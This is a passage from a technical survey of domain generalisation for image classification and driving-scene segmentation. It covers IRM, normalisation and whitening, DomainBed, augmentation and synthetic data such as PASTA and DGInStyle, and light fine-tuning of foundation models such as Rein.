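The result depends heavily on the settings. *Fishr* (2021) lists a λ of about 91,257, a warm-up of 190 steps and a learning rate given to 16 significant figures, all found by a random search over 50 trials. Small changes to the task can also make IRM fail. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that IRMv1 fails more visibly when colour is the stable feature and the digit is not. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) describes another coloured version of MNIST on which IRM did no better than ERM with either of two ways of dividing the training images into domains. A network given the digits in grey performed well on the same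 task.

### Removing style from segmentation features

Segmentation researchers often have a single source domain, such as images from the game GTA5, so they cannot compare domains to find out what varies. Instead, they decide in advance that style (colours, contrast and overall brightness) should not matter, unlike content (the objects and their positions).

A convolutional network computes each of its features at every position in the image, and the grid of values for one feature is a channel. Much of an image's style shows up in the mean and variance of each channel. Instance normalisation removes both. For a value x in channel c, it computes

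x̂ = (x − μ_c) / √(σ_c² + ε),

where μ_c and σ_c² are the mean and variance of that channel over the current image, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Batch normalisation, by contrast, relies on averages stored from training.

If a change of conditions turns every value x in a channel into ax + b, where a > 0, the mean and standard deviation change to match, so x̂ stays the same. A uniform loss of contrast is one such change. Fog would be another if it affected every pixel equally, but its effect grows with distance, so normalisation can undo only part of it. Normalisation also amplifies noise, as does any operation that restores contrast.

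Instance normalisation can remove content as well. For example, if a channel has the value 1 on people and 0 elsewhere, the normalised value of each person's pixels is 2 when people fill 20% of the image and about 10 when they fill 1%. The features of a pedestrian therefore depend on how many other pedestrians are in view. In an image with no people, normalisation can magnify faint noise in the channel until it looks like a signal.

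IBN-Net, by Xingang Pan and colleagues (2018), combines instance normalisation and batch normalisation. As Schwonberg and Gottschalk explain, Pan and colleagues found that instance normalisation removes style in the early layers but does harm in the deeper ones, where batch normalisation preserves content better. Choosing where to put each kind of normalisation proved difficult. A later design, switchable whitening, lets the network learn how to weight several kinds of normalisation for the task.

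Style also affects the way channels vary together. After instance normalisation, the covariance of channels i and j over the n positions in an image is

C_ij = (1/n) Σ_p x̂_i(p) · x̂_j(p),

where p runs over the positions. Instance whitening pushes all these covariances towards zero, for example by adding the sum of |C_ij| over all pairs of different channels to the training loss. This loses more content than normalisation does. Cars have both wheels and windows, so a channel for wheels and a channel for car windows should vary together, and whitening penalises them for it.

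RobustNet, by Sungha Choi and colleagues (2021), penalises only some of the pairs, in a method called instance selective whitening:

1. The algorithm makes a copy of each training image with altered colours or sharpness but the same content.
2. It computes C_ij for the original and for the copy, and measures how much each covariance changes.
3. It sorts the pairs of channels into groups by the size of the change, using k-means, a standard clustering method.
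4. It adds |C_ij| to the loss only for the pairs in the groups that change most.

The wheel and window channels would probably be exempt, since altering a photograph's colours does not separate a car's wheels from its windows. But the method identifies style from the altered copies, so if the alterations only affect colour and sharpness, it cannot learn which covariances a wet road or a dark sky would disturb.

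Schwonberg and Gottschalk describe two methods from other researchers that try to protect content directly. One sorts the channels by class before whitening, so that it never separates channels of the same class. The other trains the network to find clear object outlines, because instance normalisation can disturb the spatial arrangement of features.

### DomainBed

By 2020 there were dozens of methods for domain generalisation, but researchers had tested them with different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who also co-wrote the IRM paper, built a common test called DomainBed in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They compared ERM with eight other methods on seven image-classification datasets. Two are versions of MNIST, one with coloured digits and one with rotated digits. Terra Incognita contains Beery's camera-trap photographs. PACS,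 Office-Home and DomainNet mix photographs with styles such as sketches or clip art, and VLCS combines four photograph collections.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each domain in turn and trained on the others. For every method and held-out domain, they trained 20 networks with randomly drawn settings and picked one by its accuracy on spare images. They tried three sources for these images: the training domains, a training domain left out for this purpose, and the test domain. The last is unavailable when the test domain is unknown, and they included it only for comparison. They repeated the whole study three times and trained 45,900 networks in all.

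The table gives accuracy for five of the nine methods. "Source" means the network was chosen using held-out images from the training domains, and "target" means it was chosen using images from the test domain.

| Method | Coloured MNIST, source | Coloured MNIST, target | Terra Incognita, source | Terra Incognita, target | All seven, source | All seven, target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
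| ERM | 52.0 | 58.5 | 47.2 | 52.7 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| DANN | 51.5 | 58.3 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 66.4 | 68.2 |
| CORAL | 51.7 | 57.6 | 46.4 | 52.6 | 67.2 | 69.1 |
| GroupDRO | 52.0 | 61.2 | 47.0 | 53.1 | 65.5 | 68.4 |
| IRM | 51.8 | 70.2 | 47.9 | 50.9 | 66.0 | 69.2 |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point, however the networks were selected. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared their ERM networks with the best published results on four datasets, and theirs scored 0.8 to 2 points higher. They attribute this to a larger network, varied training images and careful tuning.

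IRM's advantage on Coloured MNIST appears only when the network is chosen using images from the test domain. (These scores are averages over three experiments with different test domains, so they are not comparable with the 66.9% above.) Networks that rely on colour score well on held-out images from the training domains, so choosing with those images favours networks in which the penalty had little effect. Anyone using IRM on a real problem would face the same difficulty. On the camera-trap images, the way of choosing a network also mattered more than the training method. ERM gained 5.5 points when the choice was made with test-domain images, while all nine methods were within about 3 points of one another when it was made with training-domain images.

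Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz leave open the possibility that some method could beat ERM. Twenty random draws of hyperparameters cover less of the range for a method with many hyperparameters, such as DANN, than for ERM. They also question their own datasets, because someone who needs to classify cartoons can collect cartoons to train on. They suggest self-driving cars in different cities as a more realistic test.

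### Whether the result has held

Later work has mostly supported ERM. In 2025 Piotr Teterwak and colleagues presented ERM++, a more thoroughly tuned version, and reported that it outperformed earlier ERM baselines and all recent methods on DomainBed. These comparisons use pretrained backbones, so better pretraining may explain some of the gains credited to training methods.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks to test ERM and eight specialised methods on recognising actions, diagnosing motor faults and judging the sentiment of speech. They conclude that the specialised methods improve only marginally on ERM.

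Their scores favour the methods more than that conclusion does. In diagnosing motor faults under new operating conditions, the best method, MOOSA, reached 78.2%, compared with 69.9% for ERM. In recognising kitchen activities from video, sound and motion, the best method reached 68.1%, compared with 63.0% for ERM. But the ranking changes from task to task, so a developer with a new task would not know which method to pick. For example, MBCD was the best method for kitchen activities with video and sound, but the worst of all nine, including ERM, for motor faults.

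One of the eight, JAT, uses adversarial training against a domain discriminator, as DANN does. With several source domains, its average accuracy was 0.5 to 4.1 points higher than ERM's in all ten combinations of dataset and input. These results are more consistent than DANN's on DomainBed, though none of the tasks resembles driving. Even the best methods were far less accurate than a network trained on the target domain itself, which diagnosed 99.9% of the motor faults correctly.

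Zhu and colleagues attribute ERM's strength to the choice of benchmarks. DomainBed fits this explanation, since Coloured MNIST is its only dataset whose domains differ in how images relate to labels. Arjovsky and colleagues made a related point in 2019, that people label photographs by looking at them and tend to do so in much the same way everywhere.

### Using the domain instead of ignoring it

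When the relation between images and labels changes between domains, a model may do better if its input includes information about the domain. Zhu and colleagues study this approach, which they call domain-informed ERM. The model receives the image x and information m about the domain, both during training and in use. The information could be a written description of the image style, or a batch of unlabelled images from the new domain, as in Blanchard's original version of the problem.

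By their theorem, the benefit of m is at most the probability that the best possible classifiers with and without m disagree. The margin is the probability of the most likely label minus that of the second most likely, given both x and m. The benefit is at least the average margin over all cases, counting the margin as zero wherever the two classifiers agree.

Suppose a photograph of a clay pot is equally likely to come from either of two regions. In one region the correct label is "refrigerator" 90% of the time and "cooking pot" otherwise, and in the other the proportions are reversed. A classifier given only the photograph is wrong half the time, whatever it answers. The best classifier that is also given the region is wrong 10% of the time, a benefit of 40 percentage points. The two classifiers give different answers in one region, which accounts for half of all cases, and the margin between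 the two labels' probabilities there is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. By the theorem, the benefit is between 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5, or 40 to 50 percentage points.

Here, pooled ERM cannot reach the best result, however much data it has, and neither can any method that discards what distinguishes the regions. But the theorem is about the best possible classifiers, and a real classifier has to learn from its training domains how the labels depend on m. GPS can easily identify the country a car is in, but a model trained in five countries has only five examples from which to learn how the labels depend on the country.

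## Widening the training conditions with altered and synthetic images

Developers who cannot collect images from every country and in all weathers can also train on altered copies of their existing images or on newly generated ones. They hope that, if the training images vary enough, real images from a new domain will look like one more variation. Josh Tobin and colleagues introduced this idea as domain randomisation in 2017, using simulated objects and randomly changing their colours and textures, the lighting and the camera position. Yue, Zhang and colleagues applied it to the segmentation of street scenes in *Domain Randomization and Pyramid Consistency* (2019).

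### What extra variation can teach

Training on altered images is still ERM, but over a wider range of images. If T is an alteration drawn at random, training minimises the average of

ℓ(f(T(x)), y)

over the alterations as well as over the images x and their labels y. The label stays the same, so the method needs alterations that leave it correct. The alterations must also cover, at least roughly, the ways in which the new domain differs from the old one.

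Changes of colour, contrast and surface texture, and the addition of light fog, meet both conditions fairly well. New objects and layouts are harder, because repainting an image of a German street does not add objects such as auto-rickshaws.

Training on altered images cannot restore information that an image has lost. If a program darkens a daytime photograph and adds noise until a pedestrian is invisible, the label map still marks those pixels as "person", so at best the network learns to predict pedestrians from where people tend to stand.

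### The GTA5 test

Researchers usually compare these methods by training on the GTA5 game images and testing on real photographs from the validation sets of Cityscapes (500 images), BDD100K (1,000) and Mapillary Vistas (2,000). The score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU) over 19 shared classes, averaged over the three datasets with equal weight. The backbone is normally pretrained on ImageNet photographs, but training cannot use images from the three test datasets.

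The shift from game images to photographs is large. *PASTA* (Chattopadhyay, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2022) reports that a DeepLabv3+ network with a ResNet-50 backbone scored 73.5 on GTA5 itself and 29.0 on Cityscapes.

Papers differ in how they choose the final network. Yue and colleagues chose theirs using 500 labelled images from a real dataset other than the one used for testing, such as BDD100K for a network to be tested on Cityscapes. They compare this to a car manufacturer that has pictures from Los Angeles and New York but will also sell cars in San Francisco. This setup is realistic, but it makes the test easier than one with no real street images.

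The test also contains little darkness or bad weather. *DGInStyle* (Jia, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) lists the scores of several older methods on Dark Zurich, a set of night images. SHADE, which mixes the styles of its source images, averaged 45.3 on the three standard datasets but scored 8.0 on Dark Zurich. FSDR, which randomises some of the frequencies in an image, averaged two points less than SHADE on the standard datasets but scored 9.7 on Dark Zurich.

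### Colours and frequencies

The simplest alterations change brightness, contrast, saturation and hue at random. Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained a detector with a ResNet-50 backbone to find cars in about 10,000 game images, then tested it on Cityscapes. Applying these alterations to the training images raised its average precision from 39.4 to 51.5.

Their own method, PASTA, which alters an image's frequencies, raised it to 56.3. A Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of wave patterns, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Low frequencies are the broad changes from light to dark, and high frequencies are fine detail. The phases carry most of what makes objects recognisable, while the low-frequency amplitudes depend heavily on the lighting.

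Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that high-frequency amplitudes vary less among game images than among real ones, perhaps because a game's road surfaces all look much alike. PASTA adds the missing variation in four steps:

1. Apply the Fourier transform to each colour channel and separate the amplitudes from the phases.
2. For each frequency (m, n), compute the strength of the disturbance, σ(m, n) = (2α√((m² + n²)/(H² + W²)))ᵏ + β, where H and W are the height and width of the image.
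3. Multiply each amplitude by a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation σ(m, n).
4. Recombine the new amplitudes with the old phases and invert the transform.

With the standard settings (α = 3, k = 2, β = 0.25), σ is 0.25 at frequency zero, 2.5 halfway to the highest frequency and 9.25 at the highest. Broad shading therefore changes slightly, while the finest detail changes drastically. Many of the random numbers at high frequencies are negative, which turns the corresponding waves upside down.

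On the GTA5 test, PASTA raised the average score of a DeepLabv3+ network from 27.4 to 43.8 with a ResNet-50 backbone, and from 31.5 to 45.4 with ResNet-101. Disturbing all frequencies equally scored about 4 points lower with ResNet-50. Disturbing low frequencies more than high ones reduced the average to 8.9, far below the score without any disturbance, so more variation does not always help.

PASTA also seems to make some feature-based methods unnecessary. IBN-Net and RobustNet, which normalise or whiten a network's features to remove style, beat the plain ResNet-101 by about 4 to 5 points. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues added PASTA to all three, the plain network reached 45.4, RobustNet 45.0 and IBN-Net 44.5. They call PASTA complementary to these methods, and it does improve them, but in these results neither method improved on PASTA with the plain network.

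Varied synthetic images can be more useful than unlabelled real ones. A car detector with a ResNet-101 backbone reached an average precision of 59.9 on Cityscapes after training on synthetic images altered with PASTA and RandAugment, which applies random combinations of standard alterations. The best of four adaptation methods that train on unlabelled Cityscapes images reached 53.2. Both results were well below the 70.4 reached by training on labelled Cityscapes images.

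### Borrowing the style of another picture

Random colour changes may miss combinations that occur in real photographs. Style transfer takes its combinations from an actual picture. *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (Huang and Belongie, 2017) introduced the most widely used version, adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN). It is nearly a thousand times faster than the original style-transfer method, which makes it practical for large training sets.

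Where instance normalisation removes the mean and variance of each feature channel, AdaIN replaces them with those of another image. For a value x in one channel of the content image c, with s as the style image, it computes

AdaIN(x) = σ_s · (x − μ_c)/σ_c + μ_s,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that channel in each image. If the channel has mean 10 and standard deviation 4 in a daytime image, and mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in a night image, a value of 14 becomes 1 × (14 − 10)/4 + 2 = 3.

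*Artistic Neural Style Transfer Algorithms with Activation Smoothing* (2024) describes the whole procedure. The first layers of a pretrained VGG-19 network turn the content and style images into features. AdaIN changes the statistics of the content features, and a decoder trained for this purpose turns the result back into an image. The objects stay roughly where they were, so the original label map still applies.

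The formula never reverses the order of two values in a channel, because σ_s and σ_c are positive. If a channel's values are higher on the sky than on the buildings in a daytime image, they stay higher after AdaIN, even when the style image shows lit buildings under a black sky. AdaIN can make a street darker and bluer, but it cannot add the light from headlamps.

Domain generalisation has no target image to supply the style. Schwonberg and Gottschalk describe how researchers have instead used ImageNet photographs, paintings and altered copies of the source images. One method, AdvStyle, searches for means and variances that make the task difficult for the network. The method that uses paintings needs to filter out very simple and very complex ones, because both made the results worse.

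### Randomisation with a consistency loss

A network trained on several versions of each image can still learn a separate rule for each style, and none of those rules need work for a new style. Yue and colleagues therefore add a loss that penalises differences between the network's features for different versions of the same scene. Their method, DRPC, works as follows:

1. Choose 15 sets of real images, such as the ImageNet categories "ambulance" and "tennis ball". An image-translation network repaints every synthetic street scene in the style of each set, which gives 16 versions with one shared label map.
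2. Compute the ordinary segmentation loss on all versions.
3. At each of the network's last five layers, divide the feature map into grids of 1 × 1, 2 × 2, 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 cells, and average each channel within each cell.
4. Average these values over the versions of a scene, and add each version's distance from that average to the loss.

Comparing the raw features position by position did not work well. The cell averages allow for small differences, such as an edge blurred by repainting.

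Cameras also differ in viewing angle and focal length, which style transfer does not change. To address this, Yue and colleagues add another loss that compares the features of an enlarged crop with those of the same area in the full image.

With a VGG-16 backbone, the average on the three real datasets was 27.0 without any of these steps, 32.1 with the repainted images and 33.3 with both consistency losses added, so most of the gain came from the images. Accuracy stopped rising as the number of styles approached 15, perhaps because the styles already covered most of the difference in appearance, or because so many versions made training harder.

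### Generated street scenes

Text-to-image diffusion models can add new content as well as new styles. They start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a written description called a prompt. A training image for segmentation also needs a label for every pixel, so a developer can either start from a label map and generate a picture to fit it, or generate a picture and have a network label it.

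DGInStyle, by Jia and colleagues, starts from the label maps of GTA5:

1. Fine-tune a copy of Stable Diffusion, a public diffusion model, on GTA5 images, so that it produces pictures that look like the game.
2. Train ControlNet, an additional network that steers a diffusion model with a label map, on top of this copy. The copy already supplies the look of the game, so ControlNet mainly has to learn the layout.
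3. Put the original Stable Diffusion back in place of the copy. The pictures now follow the label map without looking like a game.
4. Generate 6,000 pictures, half of them with prompts for conditions such as fog, snow, rain or night, and train the segmentation network on these and 6,000 GTA5 images.

A second pass at higher resolution redraws small objects such as distant poles, which Stable Diffusion otherwise tends to garble.

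A generated image's labels are correct only if the image matches its label map. *Generalization by Adaptation* (2023), which repaints synthetic street scenes with a diffusion model, found that this can remove pedestrians and cars. If a person vanishes but the label remains, the network learns to mark empty road as a person. Generating the image from a depth map or an outline of the original scene reduces such errors. *IELDG*, a 2025 paper on suppressing them, still names structural defects in generated images as an obstacle to generalisation.

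In *Collaborating Foundation Models for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation*, Benigmim, Roy and colleagues (2023) present CLOUDS, a method that generates images first and then labels them for training. The language model Llama 2 generates prompts that combine classes from the source dataset with varied surroundings, weather and light, and Stable Diffusion turns these into 5,000 images. A "teacher" network, whose parameters are a running average of those of the network in training, labels every pixel. SAM, a general model for outlining objects, redraws each labelled region from a few points inside it, and the network in training learns from the corrected labels.

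This allows layouts that never occurred in the game, but label quality limits the benefit. The table shows the average on the three real datasets as Benigmim and colleagues added each part.

| Backbone, pretrained as in CLIP | GTA5 only | With generated pictures | With labels corrected by SAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 50.0 | 50.7 | 53.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 51.9 | 53.3 | 54.7 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 58.5 | 58.6 | 61.5 |

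The generated images alone added between 0.1 and 1.4 points, a small gain that Benigmim and colleagues attribute to the teacher's errors on unfamiliar images. Using more than about 5,000 generated images brought no further improvement. CLOUDS also cannot add classes, because the teacher can only assign labels from GTA5, even if Stable Diffusion draws something else, such as an auto-rickshaw.

### Slow progress with older backbones

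Schwonberg and Gottschalk collected published scores on the GTA5 test. Among methods using a ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet, CSDS has the best average in their table, 48.0. That is only 0.9 points above the 47.1 that TLDR reached in 2023. Changing just the random seed can change the score by almost as much. Across six networks trained with PASTA, the standard deviation over three seeds ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 points.

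| Method | Cityscapes | BDD100K | Mapillary Vistas | Average | Images added to GTA5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RobustNet | 37.2 | 33.4 | 35.6 | 35.4 | None |
| DRPC | 42.5 | 38.7 | 38.1 | 39.8 | Real photographs, for style |
| PASTA | 45.3 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 45.4 | None |
| DGInStyle with HRDA | 46.9 | 42.8 | 50.2 | 46.6 | Generated pictures |
| TLDR | 47.6 | 44.9 | 48.8 | 47.1 | ImageNet, for style |
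| SRMA | 48.4 | 45.0 | 49.6 | 47.7 | None |
| CSDS | 48.5 | 46.1 | 49.4 | 48.0 | ImageNet, for style |
| CLOUDS | 50.6 | 44.8 | 56.6 | 50.7 | Generated pictures |

Schwonberg and Gottschalk's survey gives RobustNet an average of 38.0, but Jia and colleagues and Benigmim and colleagues both list 35.4. The survey includes CLOUDS only with a CLIP backbone, although Benigmim and colleagues report 50.7 with an ImageNet backbone. The best published ResNet-101 result was therefore higher than 48.0, though CLOUDS also used Stable Diffusion and SAM during training.

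Schwonberg and Gottschalk's objection that borrowing real photographs avoids the problem also applies to using Stable Diffusion, which was trained on a vast collection of web images. They accept, however, that borrowing is reasonable in practice. A company that has to make a car work may use any data it can get and has no reason to exclude ImageNet.

Among the best methods, borrowed photographs make little difference to the score. SRMA, which recombines the styles of the synthetic images, scores only 0.3 points below CSDS. Changing the backbone makes a much larger difference. HRDA, a segmentation method that uses no generated images, averaged 40.2 with ResNet-101 and 55.9 with MiT-B5, a newer transformer backbone.

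Stronger networks gain less from added variation. PASTA improved DeepLabv3+ (ResNet-101) by 14.0 points, SegFormer (MiT-B5) by 7.0 and HRDA (MiT-B5) by 4.2.

### Artificial fog, rain and night

A developer can train a model for a particular condition by simulating that condition on images that already have labels. For fog, a game or simulator can supply the exact distances used in the fog formula. Simulating night convincingly takes more work, because someone has to place the lamps and work out what they light. Simulating rain requires wet roads and reflections as well as streaks. The Foggy Cityscapes results left it unclear how much simulated images help in real bad weather.

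Jia and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training the same networks with and without DGInStyle's images. The mIoU scores below are on real images from ACDC and Dark Zurich. All five networks use MiT-B5 except the one marked ResNet-101.

| Source dataset | Network | ACDC, without | ACDC, with | Dark Zurich, without | Dark Zurich, with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTA5 | HRDA, ResNet-101 | 26.1 | 34.2 | 7.8 | 16.2 |
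| GTA5 | HRDA | 44.0 | 46.1 | 21.0 | 25.5 |
| Cityscapes | Plain, with colour changes | 52.4 | 55.2 | 23.0 | 26.8 |
| Cityscapes | DAFormer | 55.2 | 57.7 | 28.3 | 28.6 |
| Cityscapes | HRDA | 59.7 | 61.0 | 31.1 | 32.6 |

The Cityscapes rows are closest to a carmaker's situation, since carmakers have real daytime images. Generated images raised scores by 1.3 to 2.8 points on ACDC and by 0.3 to 3.8 points at night. As a rough comparison, the Mask2Former model that Brödermann and colleagues tested gained almost 11 points on ACDC when they trained it on real ACDC images instead of Cityscapes.

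It is unclear how much of DGInStyle's gain comes from simulated weather. When Jia and colleagues added the parts of their system one at a time to DAFormer trained on GTA5, restoring the original Stable Diffusion raised the average over five real datasets by 1.6 points. The weather prompts added another 0.3 points, mostly in bad conditions. The order in which parts are added can affect these figures, so the prompts may contribute more than 0.3 points.

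CLOUDS also generates scenes in varied weather and light. With a ResNet-50 backbone, it scored 29.4 on ACDC's night images, 52.1 in snow and 49.7 in rain, compared with 25.0, 43.9 and 42.3 for PØDA, which shifts a network's features towards a written description of the target, such as "driving at night". CLOUDS differs from PØDA in several other ways, so the generated weather may not be the reason for its higher scores.

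Generative driving simulators produce video that responds to the car's movements. In February 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo announced one called the Waymo World Model, which generates matching camera and lidar data and can simulate extreme weather that Waymo's cars have rarely or never encountered. The announcement included example scenes but no comparison, in real bad weather, of perception models trained with and without the generated data. A realistic simulated snowstorm is weak evidence on its own that such training helps, because a network can learn to rely on details of the simulation that real snow lacks.

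## Large pretrained models and light fine-tuning

PASTA, which alters the frequencies of training images, raised a ResNet-101 network's average on the GTA5 test by 14 points. *Stronger, Fewer, & Superior* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tried it with DINOv2, a much larger backbone pretrained on 142 million images, and the average went from 61.7 to 61.5. Pretraining had apparently already given DINOv2 most of what PASTA could add.

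A ResNet pretrained on ImageNet has to learn much of what it needs about streets from the source images, so researchers alter those images or penalise features that depend on style. A vision foundation model may already have features that work at night or in India, in which case the source images only have to teach it the task. The difficulty is fine-tuning the model without losing those features.

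### What the models learn from

CLIP learned from images paired with captions. One network turns each image into a vector, and another does the same for each caption. Training raises the similarity between an image and its own caption and lowers its similarity to the other captions in the batch. Zhang and Tan (2025), in *Mamba as a Bridge*, argue that this makes text vectors good anchors across domains, because the word "car" accompanies photographs of cars in all sorts of conditions. But a caption describes the whole image, so CLIP learns little about where things are. When Zhang and Tan compared the word "car" with each part of a street image, the matching area covered only part of the cars.

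DINOv2, which Meta released in 2023, is trained without captions or labels. A student network learns to match the output of a teacher network when the two receive different crops of the same image. As in CLOUDS, the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The student also has to predict the teacher's features for some small square patches that are hidden from it. This second task produces useful features for each patch, which segmentation needs.

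DINOv3 (2025) applies the same approach to about 1.7 billion images and a network of 7 billion parameters. Very long training tends to blur the differences between patches. DINOv3 therefore adds a loss, Gram anchoring, that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the network.

To test such features without further training of the backbone, Wei and colleagues froze the parameters of several backbones and trained only a Mask2Former decoder on GTA5. DINOv2 averaged 61.1 on the three real datasets, compared with 47.1 for TLDR, the best earlier method in their comparison, which used a ResNet-101. Size alone cannot explain this gap, because MAE, an equally large network that learned to fill in hidden parts of ImageNet pictures, averaged 43.0 with the same decoder. DINOv2 and MAE differ in both their data and their training objective, so the comparison doesn't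 show which of these mattered more.

### How fine-tuning can damage features

Ananya Kumar and colleagues showed in 2022 that fine-tuning a whole network can give lower accuracy in new domains than training only its last layer. A small example illustrates one reason. Suppose a pretrained feature is a·x₁ + b·x₂, where a = b = 1, x₁ is a cue that occurs only by day, and x₂ is a cue that occurs only at night. A new last layer multiplies the feature by w, and the correct output is x₁ + x₂. The source images were all taken by day, so x₂ is always zero in them.

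Training only w brings it to 1, which is correct for both kinds of image. Training everything also changes a, but never b, because b has no effect on daytime images. If w starts at 0.28, training everything in small steps ends near w = 0.8 and a = 1.25. Their product is 1, so the daytime outputs are correct, but the night outputs are 20% too small because the last layer has adjusted to a feature that changed only for daytime images.

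Freezing a backbone such as CLIP or DINOv2 has a drawback, because neither model was trained to label road scenes. Light fine-tuning is a compromise that keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of new ones to adjust the features.

### Rein

Rein, a method from Wei and colleagues, inserts a correction between the layers of a frozen backbone. The output of layer i, fᵢ, has one row of c numbers for each image patch.

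1. Each layer has its own set of m tokens, Tᵢ. A token is a vector of c numbers that starts at random values and changes during training.
2. Rein compares every patch with every token by computing Sᵢ = softmax(fᵢTᵢᵀ/√c). The softmax turns each patch's similarities into positive weights that add up to 1.
3. For each patch, it adds up the tokens in proportion to these weights, after passing the tokens through a small linear layer. It leaves out the first token.
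4. A second linear layer, with weights W and offset b, takes this sum, gᵢ, and the patch's own features and produces the correction Δfᵢ = (gᵢ + fᵢ)W + b.
5. Layer i + 1 receives fᵢ + Δfᵢ instead of fᵢ.

With three tokens and scaled similarities of 0, 2 and 1, the weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, so the patch's sum consists mostly of the second token. If the similarity to the first token is 5 instead, its weight is 0.94, which leaves only 0.06 for the other two. The sum therefore contributes almost nothing to a patch that is very similar to the first token, although the second linear layer can still change the patch's features.

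Different patches can receive different corrections, so Rein can change the features of a car without changing those of the road beside it. Rein also uses the tokens to produce the decoder's queries, which is meant to strengthen the link between tokens and objects. In Mask2Former, a query is a vector from which the decoder produces one region of the image and its class.

The large version of DINOv2 has 304 million parameters, and Rein adds 2.99 million. The backbone has 24 layers with 1,024 features per patch, so storing 100 tokens for each layer directly would take 2.46 million parameters. Rein instead builds each set of tokens by multiplying a 100 × 16 matrix by a 16 × 1,024 matrix, which needs 0.43 million parameters across all layers. Rein's two linear layers are shared across the backbone and account for another 2.1 million. The remaining parameters produce the queries.

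Wei and colleagues trained five backbones on GTA5 in three ways, always with a trainable decoder. The scores are averages on the GTA5 test.

| Backbone | Fully fine-tuned | Frozen | Rein |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 51.1 | 52.4 | 57.4 |
| MAE | 54.2 | 43.0 | 54.3 |
| SAM | 56.9 | 54.2 | 57.9 |
| EVA02 | 60.9 | 56.2 | 63.6 |
| DINOv2 | 61.7 | 61.1 | 64.3 |

EVA02 combines training on hidden patches with features from CLIP. CLIP was the only backbone for which full fine-tuning did worse than freezing, so any damage from fine-tuning was usually smaller than the benefit of learning the task. Rein beat both methods on every backbone, though its lead over full fine-tuning was negligible for MAE. MAE's pretraining was narrower, so there may have been less for full fine-tuning to damage.

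Rein's design matters less than the general approach. With DINOv2, three other light fine-tuning methods averaged between 62.7 and 63.3. One of them, LoRA, adds a product of two thin matrices to some of the backbone's weights.

The baseline has also risen since then. *Rein++* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2025), an extension of the method, reports 65.5 for the frozen DINOv2, 4.4 points above the 2024 figure and higher than Rein's original score. The decoder or its training must have changed, and that change added more than the 3.2 points Rein originally gained over the frozen backbone. Larger backbones did not help in that comparison either. A giant version of DINOv2 scored 65.1, and InternVL, with 6 billion parameters, scored 61.1.

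More varied synthetic images still made a large difference. Rein with DINOv2 scored 66.4 on Cityscapes after training on GTA5. Adding SYNTHIA raised the score to 68.1, and then adding UrbanSyn, a newer synthetic set, raised it to 78.4. Adding a sixteenth of the Cityscapes training images, fewer than 200, raised it to 82.5.

### Other ways to change little

SoMA, which Seokju Yun and colleagues first called SoRA, trains part of each weight matrix instead of adding tokens. Any matrix W is a sum of simple components,

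W = Σₖ σₖ uₖvₖᵀ,

where uₖ and vₖ are vectors of length 1 and the singular value σₖ is the strength of component k. SoMA freezes the strong components and trains only a few of the weakest. This relies on the assumption that the strong components carry most of the general knowledge from pretraining, so changes to the weak ones do little harm.

FADA splits the features into frequency bands with a Haar wavelet transform, which replaces neighbouring values with their average and half their difference. For example, 6 and 2 become 4 and 2. FADA then adapts the bands separately to keep style apart from content.

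Causal-Tune, by Zhang and colleagues, also works with frequencies. They observed blotches in DINOv2's feature maps that light fine-tuning did not remove, and attributed them to very low and very high frequencies. Causal-Tune transforms each layer's features into frequencies, weakens both extremes with a filter and adjusts the rest with learnable tokens. The filter completely removes the zero-frequency component, which is each channel's average, much as instance normalisation does. Zhang and colleagues call the middle frequencies "causal", but they chose them by inspecting filtered images and did not test for causation.

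Other methods use text. tqdm makes its decoder's queries from the names of the 19 classes, which CLIP's text network turns into vectors. Zhang and Tan's MFuser combines this with two frozen image backbones, DINOv2 for precise location and a CLIP-like model for the link to words. Using both doubles the number of patch vectors, which would quadruple the comparisons in ordinary attention, where every vector is compared with every other. MFuser instead uses Mamba, a network that processes the vectors in sequence, so the computation only doubles.

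Joining the two frozen backbones without the fusion modules gave an average of 64.7 on the GTA5 test, lower than either backbone alone (65.1 and 66.2). Adding the fusion modules raised this to 68.2. Two CLIP-like backbones together reached only 66.7, which supports the claim that DINOv2 contributes something different.

A ResNet can also benefit from CLIP. In *LASA*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) froze a ResNet-50 with CLIP's parameters and used phrases such as "a car in rain" to alter its features during training. The table gives averages on the GTA5 test.

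| Method | Backbone | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CSDS | ResNet-101, pretrained on ImageNet | 48.0 |
| LASA | ResNet-50, pretrained as in CLIP | 54.9 |
| HRDA | MiT-B5 | 55.9 |
| Rein | DINOv2 | 64.3 |
| Causal-Tune | DINOv2 | 65.4 |
| FADA | DINOv2 | 66.1 |
| tqdm | EVA02 | 66.1 |
| MFuser | DINOv2 and EVA02 | 68.2 |
| SoMA | DINOv2 | 68.3 |

Switching to foundation models improved results more than several years of new methods for ResNets did. The difference between MFuser and SoMA is too small to show which is better, since changing the random seed alone can change a score by more.

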